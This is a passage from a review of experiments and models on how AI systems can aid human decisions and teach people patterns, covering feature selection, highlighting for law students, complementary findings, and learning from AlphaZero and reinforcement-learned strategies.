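Guo and Spiess prove that there is no limit to this kind of damage. In their example, one feature is 0 or 1, the other is 0 or a large odd number B, and all four combinations are equally likely. The rule reveals the small feature when their sum is odd and the large one when it is even. A sophisticated reader can always deduce the hidden feature, but a naive reader guesses its average, and half the time the hidden feature is the large one. Her expected error is (B² + 1)/8, or 10.25 if B is 9. Always revealing the large feature would keep it at 0.25 for any B.

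A rule designed for naive readers deprives sophisticated readers of information they could have got from a code, and this loss can also be arbitrarily large. But under any given rule, a sophisticated reader with correct beliefs about the cases and the rule does at least as well on average as a naive one. A rule that works for naive readers is therefore safe for both groups, and Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers.

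The best codes are also hard to find. For a naive reader, a designer can take each case separately, try every permitted set of features and keep the one that leaves the smallest error. That doesn't work for a sophisticated reader, because what she infers from a choice depends on every other case in which the rule makes the same choice, so changing the rule for one patient changes what she infers about others. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for her is NP-hard, even if all the features are yes-or-no and the algorithm can show only one. This means that no known method solves every large instance in a practical amount of time.

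### Showing what is surprising

Trying every set also becomes slow for naive readers when k is large. With 43 features, there are 12,341 sets of three and nearly 2 billion sets of ten. A greedy algorithm avoids this by adding one feature at a time, always the one that most reduces the reader's error given those already picked.

The greedy algorithm does as well as trying every set when the features are yes-or-no and independent, and the reader's aim is to reconstruct all of them. If a feature is present in a share p of cases and has the value x (1 or 0) in this one, leaving it out adds (x − p)² to a naive reader's error. So the best features to show are those whose values are furthest from what she would expect.

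A fixed list, which shows the same features for every patient, would instead contain the features that are most uncertain on average, which are those present in about half of patients. It would never include a sign that one patient in a hundred has, because leaving that sign out adds only about 0.01 to the loss on average, even though it adds 0.98 for the patient who has it.

Guo and Spiess also calculate what happens as the number of features becomes very large. If each feature is present in 10 per cent of cases and the algorithm can show 5 per cent of the features, the average error per feature is about 0.086 with a fixed list. Showing the most surprising features instead lowers it to about 0.050 for naive readers and 0.045 for sophisticated ones, so naive readers get most of the benefit that sophisticated readers do.

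Features in a medical record are rarely independent. A patient with a severe infection might have a high temperature, a fast pulse and a raised white cell count, all surprising and all signs of the same infection. A rule that ranked features only by surprise could fill the screen with them. The greedy algorithm is less likely to do this, because after picking the temperature it accounts for what a reader who has seen it would expect the pulse to be.

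When signs are correlated, showing a true fact can also make the reader's estimates worse. Suppose a patient can have sign A, sign B or neither, each with probability one third, but never both. This patient has neither. At first, the reader gives each sign a probability of one third, so her total squared error is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If the screen shows her that A is absent, she raises the probability of B to a half, and her error rises to 0.25. If the screen can show at most one sign, showing nothing is best for this patient.

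If it could show both, her error would be zero. But a greedy algorithm that stops when no single feature helps would never show both. Guo and Spiess give examples in which the cruder rule of showing the largest surprises beats the greedy one, so neither is best for every problem.

### A simulation with house prices

Guo and Spiess tested these rules on records of 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area from the American Housing Survey. Each home had 44 characteristics, including its size, number of bathrooms and owner-reported price. The algorithm could reveal any of them except the price. The reader had to estimate the price and the other hidden characteristics, and half the score depended on the price.

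This exercise used a formula in place of human readers. The formula used the average of every characteristic and how strongly each was correlated with the others. The table gives the error of a naive simulated reader of this kind, on a scale where 1 is the error with nothing revealed.

| Features shown | Best fixed list tested | Largest surprises | Greedy choice for each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.929 | 0.392 |
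| 3 | 0.575 | 0.632 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.460 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

With ten features, the greedy choice had less than half the error of the fixed list and did better than showing all 43. A version that added features until the next one would not help typically stopped at 25 and had an error of 0.132.

These figures overstate how well the greedy algorithm would work in practice, because it chose features by how close they brought the reader's estimate to the home's actual price, which a system advising a buyer wouldn't know. Guo and Spiess attribute its advantage over showing every feature to the noise that minor features add to the reader's estimate. Minor features can push the estimate the wrong way for some homes, but an algorithm can't identify those homes without knowing their prices. A real system could instead choose features that bring the estimate close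 to its own predicted price, but then showing ten features could hardly do better than showing all 43.

The surprise-based rule is the only case-by-case rule in the table that doesn't use the price, and it did worse than the fixed list. It also doesn't account for overlap between features or how much each one matters, so a better rule could probably beat the fixed list without using the price. The simulation doesn't include such a rule, so it doesn't show how much a real system would gain by choosing features separately for each case.

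Guo and Spiess also simulated sophisticated readers. With three features chosen greedily, the sophisticated reader had an error of 0.229 and the naive one 0.271 on artificial homes that matched the readers' assumptions. On the real homes, the sophisticated reader did slightly worse than the naive one (0.264 against 0.249), probably because the assumptions fitted those homes less well. Drawing conclusions from what a system leaves out can therefore increase error when the reader's assumptions about the cases are slightly wrong, and people's assumptions are likely to be much cruder than those in the formula.

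### Law students reading complaints

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested a different form of highlighting on 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read the same three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions with definite answers, such as where a company could be served with papers. They also judged whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. The students had no time limit, and each earned $20.

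The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of four versions: no AI help, a one-sentence summary of the complaint, highlighting, or both. The highlighting was a by-product of the commercial model that wrote the summaries, and it shaded each word by how much weight the model had given it. It was therefore a feature attribution for the summary, which students given only the highlighting never saw.

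Students with no help took an average of 1,338 seconds, or just over 22 minutes. Those with highlighting alone took 941 seconds, about 30 per cent less. The summary alone made no significant difference. Students who had both were faster than those with no help, but seemed slower than those with only highlighting. Nielsen and colleagues take this as a sign that there can be too much AI help, but the evidence is weak because the difference from highlighting alone was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

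Accuracy on the factual questions was between 85.4 and 87.7 per cent in all four groups. Students with highlighting were no less likely than the others to read to the end, and their written explanations were about as long. A statistical test ruled out a difference in accuracy of more than about 7 percentage points between the best and worst groups. The test could have missed a smaller loss, and some lawyers might consider even a 3-point loss unacceptable for the time saved.

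It is unclear why the highlighting helped. If it had pointed students to the answers, they might have done better on questions whose answers were highlighted, but they didn't. However, students could search for as long as they liked, so a useful highlight might have saved time without changing accuracy. Comparing how long they took over questions with and without highlighted answers would be a better test. Nielsen and colleagues also report, from a parallel study, that highlighting didn't change how students divided their time between the parts of a document. Nor did it make them more confident, though only 68 students answered the question about confidence.

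The choice of what to highlight may matter. In an earlier study by Norkute, who also worked on this experiment, and other colleagues, two legally trained employees checked the same model's summaries. Shading by the model's weights cut the time per document from 148 to 83 seconds, while highlighting the words that appeared in the summary saved no time. Two people are too few to be sure, but the larger experiment could usefully have included a random or deliberately poor set of highlights.

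The students could also read the whole document, whereas in Guo and Spiess's model, whatever the algorithm leaves out stays hidden. A student who distrusted the highlighting could ignore it, so badly chosen highlights would mostly have wasted time. The researchers also used only the 58 out of 100 complaints for which two attorneys had rated the AI model's summary good enough to publish. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about highlighting from an AI model that has misread the document.

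### Telling people what the model knows

Highlighting is meant for cases where the algorithm has the relevant features and the person lacks time to find them. When the person has information that the algorithm lacks, it may help more to show her which features the algorithm used, so that she can tell what is missing.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied this in three online experiments on forecasting. They suspected that people combine an algorithm's prediction with their own by taking an average, and that they give the algorithm about the same weight every time, whether or not they know something it doesn't. They call this naive advice weighting. (It is a different kind of naivety from that of Guo and Spiess's reader, who may use the features she sees perfectly well.)

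For example, an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas. The manager knows that a promotion, which the algorithm has no data on, will add 40 sales, so she predicts 140. If she gives the two predictions equal weight, her final forecast is 120, which is too close to the algorithm's. For scarves, she has no special information and guesses 80, while the algorithm again predicts 100. Averaging gives 90, but she would have done better to use the algorithm's forecast unchanged, so no single weight is right for both products.

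In the first experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products after seeing the algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by between 20 and 61 per cent. In the second, participants could see which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and their error fell by 25 per cent. The third experiment discouraged averaging and encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information, which reduced error by 34 per cent.

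These effects are large for such simple help. A list of the algorithm's inputs can be the same for every case, and nobody has to interpret a heatmap or work out which words influenced a prediction. The manager only has to notice that promotions aren't on the list and know how much difference a promotion makes. Many real cases are less clear-cut. A doctor might see that a model had no access to the patient's history but not know how much that history should change the estimate.

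### Searching for what a recommendation lacks

Someone shown a list of inputs still has to find the missing information. *ComplLLM* describes a way to train a language model to find it. The model reads a text, such as a radiology report, along with a recommendation from another source, and lists findings in the text that the recommendation doesn't already reflect.

The training aims to maximise complementary value, building on the 2025 work by Guo, Wu and colleagues on the different information that people and models hold. If Z is the recommendation, S the list of findings and R the best score that an ideal reasoner could reach, then the aim is to make

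R_(S and Z) − R_Z

as large as possible. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads all the training texts, draws up a common list of possible findings and marks which are present in each text.
2. A statistical model estimates how the outcome depends on the findings and the recommendation together.
3. For each training case, a program picks the smallest set of findings that most improves on the recommendation. A language model, Qwen3-8B, learns to reproduce these sets.
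4. Reinforcement learning then rewards Qwen for findings that add value beyond the recommendation. A list that includes a finding not in the text earns nothing.

The model uses the outcome only during training. After that, it needs just the text and the recommendation, so it avoids the problem that the greedy algorithm had in the housing simulation.

To create a test with a known answer, the researchers built recommendations that deliberately ignored two findings in radiology reports, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. They then scored how well different methods identified the missing findings for each patient, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model scored 0.67. The same kind of model scored about 0.4 when the researchers gave it only instructions or examples. It suggested sensible findings but often matched them to the wrong patients.

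The researchers also ran a preregistered experiment in which 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The recommendation came from one demographic group of annotators, and the correct answer was the majority view of all annotators. Each participant judged 28 conversations, seven with each kind of help.

| Help in addition to the recommendation | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
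|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 46.0 to 53.9 |
| Findings that predict the answer, chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0 | 44.0 to 51.9 |
| Findings that the recommendation lacks | 60.9 | 56.7 to 65.1 |
| A direct prediction from a strong model | 48.2 | 43.8 to 52.3 |

The findings chosen to complement the recommendation raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, while those chosen only because they predicted the answer did not improve it. This suggests that it matters whether the person already has the information.

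As with the cues about AI-written posts, people might have treated the findings as a hint about the answer. The last row of the table is some evidence against this, because a direct prediction is a much plainer hint and it didn't help at all. But people may have ignored a bare prediction that contradicted the recommendation while accepting a finding that came with a description. The prediction's failure to help is also odd, since predictions improved people's judgements in many other experiments. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so participants may have seen no reason to give up their own view for a model's.

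A cardiologist and an internist reviewed findings for six patients with possible heart problems and mostly thought the findings made medical sense. The cardiologist noticed that the model had missed one patient's history of heart disease. In another case, the internist thought the findings might agree with the original prediction without adding to it. Both liked the idea, and the cardiologist thought it could help emergency doctors with less training in cardiology.

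The method drops findings that are rare in the training data because it can't estimate their value reliably, and *ComplLLM* acknowledges that some of these may matter to experts. But these are the cases where Guo and Spiess's analysis suggests that choosing features for each case is most valuable. A finding that one patient in a thousand has could be the most important one to show that patient's doctor. Hospitals could partly address this by letting doctors specify rare findings that the system must always show.

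The information people lack will also change. A doctor who has seen the same finding highlighted for fifty patients may start to look for it herself, and it would then be more useful for the system to show her something else. A designer might even choose features for what they teach, although those features would help somewhat less with the current decision.

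## Whether people learn a pattern and keep it

A doctor who works with highlighted findings may learn to spot them herself, or she may come to rely on the highlighting. Her decisions could be equally good in both cases while the highlighting is on, so she has to be tested without it to find out whether she has learned the pattern.

### The test that learning requires

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a measure for this, which they call the skilling effect. If Y_t is the outcome of a person's decision number t, then

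skilling effect = average Y_t (aid until t, none at t) − average Y_t (no aid at any time)

The effect is negative if people who have lost the aid do worse than people who never had it.

Suppose clinicians diagnose 70 per cent of chest X-rays correctly without AI, 82 per cent with heatmaps, and 76 per cent of a new set after the heatmaps are removed. A control group that reads the same number of films without any AI improves from 70 to 75 per cent. The clinicians who used heatmaps kept 6 of the 12 points they gained, but practice alone could explain 5 of those 6, which leaves a skilling effect of 1 point.

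A test of whether people have learned a pattern needs new cases, because people can remember the answers to old ones. It also needs a period in which people work without the AI, and a control group that practised without it. Ideally, the control group gets the same feedback, since people who learn the right answer after each case may improve regardless of what the AI shows them. A test in the same session shows whether people have learned a pattern, but researchers need another test days or weeks later to show whether they keep it.

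Few trials are designed to measure whether people learn a pattern from an aid and keep it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. In one common design, each person gets the aid on a random selection of cases. If people learn something from the aided cases, they also do better on the unaided ones, which makes the aid look less useful than it was. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the aid at different times for different people, with some people having it throughout and others never having it.

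### A strategy that costs points at first

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that meets most of these requirements. Its 1,155 participants played a game on networks of 12 nodes joined by links. A player made ten moves along the links, and each move changed the player's score by between −50 and +400 points. Players could see only the links leading out of nodes they had visited.

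The links worth 400 were in a part of the network that players could reach only by taking at least three links that cost 50 points each. The highest possible scores with and without those losses were

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

10 × 200 = 2,000

Always taking the best link in view can earn a steady 200 points a move, but it never leads to the 400-point reward. A person who accepts one or two losses and then turns back loses points without reaching the large rewards. People also tended to avoid losses. Their odds of taking a path with three losses were about 0.3 times the odds for random moves.

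The machine players were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They started with random moves, so they took losses that people would have avoided. Over 20,000 training games, which took about five minutes, they first settled on the steady 200s and then moved to the better strategy.

Brinkmann and colleagues then created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines, and everyone else was human. People in later generations practised on two networks and then chose a player from the previous generation to learn from. They saw the average scores of five candidates but not whether each was a person or a machine. They watched the chosen player's moves on four networks, copied them and tried each network themselves. They then played four new networks alone, and the next generation could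 learn from those games.

Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the strategy. In all 15 populations that began with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and in 9 of them people were still using it in the last generation.

| Populations that began with machines, compared with all-human ones | Generations 1 to 4 | Generation 1 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
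| Extra points per network (95% interval) | 309 (197 to 421) | 405 (293 to 514) | 229 (72 to 407) |
| Odds that a move matched the machines' choice (95% interval) | 2.4 times (1.8 to 3.1) | 3.1 times (2.4 to 4.1) | 1.9 times (1.3 to 2.8) |

(The machines belonged to generation 0, so generation 1 was the only one that could learn from them directly.)

People in generation 4 had learned from people who had also learned from other people, and they still earned about 229 points more per network than people in the control populations. This is good evidence of learning because the final networks were new, there was no demonstration to copy, and the control populations had the same practice and the same chance to learn from each other. The populations kept the strategy by passing it on, but a typical participant finished in about 14 minutes, and nobody tested whether individuals would remember it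 a week later.

The advantage also seems to have shrunk over the generations, as expected given that six populations lost the strategy. It might have shrunk faster if good players had been harder to identify. Participants saw a list of the candidates' average scores, and nearly 87 per cent chose the candidate with the highest score. In generation 1, 90 per cent chose a machine. A junior doctor has no such list for her colleagues. In the researchers' simulations, good strategies failed to spread or last when they were hard to pass on, and the problem was worse when rewards were noisy or people were poor at identifying the best performers.

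Brinkmann and colleagues also had to adjust the task to get this result. In pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without a machine's help and couldn't learn the ones that needed a long, exact sequence of moves. The experiment shows that people can learn and pass on a strategy they would almost never have found themselves, but it doesn't show how many patterns in a medical model are both that hard to find and possible to learn.

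### What people did and what they could say

Participants also wrote down their strategy, knowing that nobody in the next generation would read it. Three annotators, who didn't know which population each text came from, marked whether it mentioned deliberately accepting losses. In the populations that began with machines, about 30 to 50 per cent of people in each generation mentioned it. In the all-human populations almost nobody did, except in the one where a player had discovered the strategy. In that population's last generation, four of the eight players learned the strategy and four described it, though they may not have been the same four.

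The three measures can give different results for the same person. A score above 2,000 is possible only with the strategy, so it is the clearest sign that someone used it. Matching the machines' moves is weaker evidence, because anyone who can see a link worth 400 will take it. The written answers could miss people who used the strategy but didn't think to mention it, and could include people who knew the idea but failed to carry it out.

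Here, people's use of the strategy matched their descriptions of it fairly well, probably because it can be stated simply as "Take the losses first." The features in the mug shots were much harder to describe, both for people who learned from morphed faces and for the court staff who forecast judges' decisions well. Written answers would therefore be a poor test of whether a radiologist has learned a visual pattern.

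### Tips from a virtual kitchen

When a pattern fits into a sentence, a system can tell people the pattern. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) developed a way to extract such sentences from a learned policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. Participants managed a virtual kitchen with a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and had to complete four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needed chopping, cooking and plating, and some workers were faster than others at each job. Giving an idle worker a job they were slow at could delay the jobs after it.

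The method has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning estimates Q*(s, a), the result of taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly from then on.
2. A first group of people plays the game without tips, and the researchers record every move.
3. For each possible tip, a program replaces people's recorded moves with the tip's action wherever the tip applies, and adds up the Q* values. It chooses the tip with the highest average total.

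This favours tips that correct serious mistakes over tips that correct frequent but harmless ones. It assumes that people who follow the tip will face roughly the same situations as before.

The researchers randomly assigned new participants to four groups. One group got no tip, one got the program's tip, and one got the tip that experienced players recommended most often. The last group got a tip from a simpler program that looked for differences between people's decisions and the ideal policy without considering how much each difference hurt performance.

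In the first version of the game, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. Those who received the program's tip ("Chef should never plate") needed an average of 22.5 steps in the last round, where the minimum was 20. Of this group, 35 per cent played perfectly, compared with 24 per cent of those who received no tip.

In the second version, 1,011 people played two rounds with a full staff, and then the chef left. The program's tip for the remaining four rounds was "Server should cook twice". In the last round, 19 per cent of the people who saw this tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1 per cent of every other group. People without a tip took four rounds to reach the level this group reached in its first.

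Many participants ignored the tip at first. They had just learned that the server cooked slowly, which was a good reason to keep the server away from the grill until the chef left. The share who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds. More people followed the experienced players' tip, "Server should cook once", although it was wrong. A well-learned pattern can therefore make the next one harder to accept.

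People who saw the program's tip also adopted other parts of the ideal plan that nobody had told them about, such as having the server chop once. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that people combined the tip with their own experience. That is plausible, but some of these changes may follow almost automatically, because a server who is cooking leaves the sous-chef free for other work. In the journal version, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers point out that following a tip can do harm if people don't adjust the rest of their plan.

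The experiment had a proper control group, but the tip stayed on the screen in every round it applied to, and the kitchen was the same each time. The experiment therefore shows only that people can use a tip and get better at using it with practice. Removing the tip from the screen might not have made much difference, since "Server should cook twice" is easy to remember. A kitchen with different workers would have been a harder test, because players would have had to know why the tip worked.

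### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Some patterns may be impossible to state in a sentence, even for experts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach four chess grandmasters such patterns. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays far better than any person.

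To find a concept, the researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

Here z_t⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred sequence, and z_t⁻ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's components, sets most of those components to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The researchers discarded concepts that human games already seemed to contain, and concepts that another AI system couldn't learn from examples.

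Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts without help. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
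|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four players improved on new puzzles, without help. They are among the strongest in the world, so it would be remarkable if a dozen or so examples had taught them something new about chess. But no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. Even if all the puzzles were equally hard, the margin of error on the 21-point improvement would be about 18 points.

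The correct answers in this study were the moves AlphaZero chose. After studying a dozen of its solutions, a grandmaster might guess that the answer would be a quiet, surprising move and look for one. That would raise the score even if the grandmaster had not understood the particular concept. Puzzles from a concept the player had not studied would help to separate learning a concept from getting a general feel for AlphaZero's style, because that feel should raise scores on those puzzles too.

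Some players seem to have recognised patterns that they didn't use. In the final puzzles, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players favoured familiar strategies. The teaching also failed for at least one concept, which involved valuing space above material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the teaching, then missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

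### Right answers with wrong reasons

The machine players' strategy and AlphaZero's moves were worth learning, but an explanation can also teach people something false, even when the advice that comes with it is correct. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Be Fooled* with 160 people who learned to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture apart.

Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with help and finally six new ones alone. The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to each kind of help. The AI's answers came from GPT-4o and were always right. Its incorrect explanations attributed features visible in the picture to the wrong style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

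| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct before (%) | Correct with help (%) | Correct afterwards, alone (%) | Score for descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| AI's answer | 52 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Answer and correct explanation | 59 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

Spitzer and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. People who had read incorrect explanations did about as well afterwards as people who had seen only the AI's answers, and better than people who had no help. They scored 9 points lower than people who had read correct explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and the group with correct explanations had started about 7 points ahead. Accuracy fell sharply in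 all three AI groups once the help ended, as expected, since the help had consisted of the right answers.

People who had read wrong explanations alongside the correct labels described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046), though not significantly worse than the other two groups. Seeing twelve correctly labelled buildings may have been enough to teach them roughly what each style looks like, but they had also read a wrong explanation for each label. Someone in this position can sort buildings fairly well and still teach others to sort them badly. In a hospital, the harm might appear only when a doctor trains a student or meets a case in which the false reason and the true one lead to different diagnoses.

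Correct explanations did not clearly help people learn either. Accuracy rose by about 14 points from the first test to the last, both among people who read them and among people who saw only the answers. Only the AI groups saw the right labels, which weakens the comparison with the group that had no help, because labelled photographs alone might have taught people just as much.

### The cost of teaching a feature

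If people can learn from what a system shows them, its designer has to decide whether to show features that help with the current case or with later ones. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) analyse this choice mathematically in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. In their example, many weather apps show humidity because people know how to read it, although the dew point better indicates how uncomfortable the air will feel.

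In their model, a doctor predicts an outcome from test results. Test i has a true weight a_i, which is how much the outcome changes with the result, and the doctor believes that the weight is h_i. The tests are independent of each other, and their results are on a common scale. The algorithm knows both sets of weights and chooses which tests the doctor sees. Her average squared error is then

error = sum of (a_i − h_i)² over the tests shown + sum of a_i² over the tests hidden

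Hiding a test from a doctor loses all the information in it, but showing it adds an error that grows with how badly she misreads it. If she misreads it badly enough, hiding the test is better.

Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests whose true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, so she greatly overrates test 1, the most informative one, and weights test 2 correctly. If the screen can show only one test, the best choice for the next patient is test 2, with an error of 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. Showing test 1 would give an error of (0.3 − 0.8)² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

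But suppose also that the doctor learns the true weight of a test after using it once. From the second patient on, showing test 1 gives an error of 0.05, while showing test 2 still gives 0.10.

| Patients seen | Total error, always test 2 | Total error, always test 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

If the AI always shows the doctor the test that is most useful for the current patient, she never learns to read the best test. The benefit of teaching her to read it starts with the sixth patient.

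The answer also depends on how much the designer values later patients. Noti and colleagues multiply the error for each successive patient by a further factor of δ, which is between 0 and 1. In this example, teaching is worthwhile if δ is above 0.8. They prove more generally that the case for showing more informative tests is stronger when δ is higher or the doctor learns faster. They also prove that the algorithm never needs to change which tests it shows. The doctor's beliefs about a test don't change while it is hidden, so if teaching it would be worthwhile later, it is already worthwhile now.

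In the model, the doctor eventually learns the true weight of any test she keeps seeing. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because the physicians who saw whether 60 fictitious patients recovered still rated a useless drug as effective. If the doctor in the example never corrected her reading of test 1, showing it to her would triple her error for as long as she worked. Even if she learns, the first patient gets a worse prediction so that later patients can get better ones. Noti and colleagues suggest relying on people's existing knowledge in emergencies. Where possible, it would be better still to teach the doctor the test's weight on old cases with known outcomes, so that no patient gets a worse prediction while she learns.

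### When one test hints at another

The conclusion that the selection never needs to change depends on the tests being independent. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) shows that this conclusion can be badly wrong when the tests are correlated. The doctor in the paper estimates the hidden results from the ones she sees, much as Guo and Spiess's naive reader does, and then applies her beliefs about every test, including the hidden ones. She corrects her belief about a test only when she sees its result.

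In one example, two tests each have a true weight of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The doctor starts out believing that neither matters, and the screen can show only one at a time. If it always shows test 1, she learns that test 1 has a weight of 1 but still believes test 2 has none, and her squared error settles at 1. If the screen alternates until she has learned both weights, she can also use test 1 to estimate test 2, and her squared error falls to 0.36.

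For two equally important tests like these, Guan and colleagues calculate how strong the correlation must be before alternating is better:

ρ* = √[ (1 − δ) / (1 − δ/α²) ]

Each time the doctor sees a test, her squared error about its weight shrinks by a factor of α². If the squared error halves each time (α² = 2), alternating is better when the correlation is above about 0.43 for δ = 0.9, or above about 0.14 for δ = 0.99. With more tests, the best policy is to vary the selection for a while and then settle on a fixed set. Finding that policy is NP-hard, but in simulations the best varied phase was longer when correlations were stronger.

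No people took part in this study, and the result depends on how the model assumes the doctor learns. In the model, she learns the true weight of test 1, which is 1, by using the test repeatedly. A real doctor who saw only test 1 and the outcomes might notice that the outcome rises by about 1.8 for each unit of the test, because a high result on test 1 usually comes with a high result on test 2. She would then predict as well as anyone could from test 1 alone, without learning that test 2 matters. Her mistake would show only when the two results were no longer correlated, for instance in a hospital with different patients.
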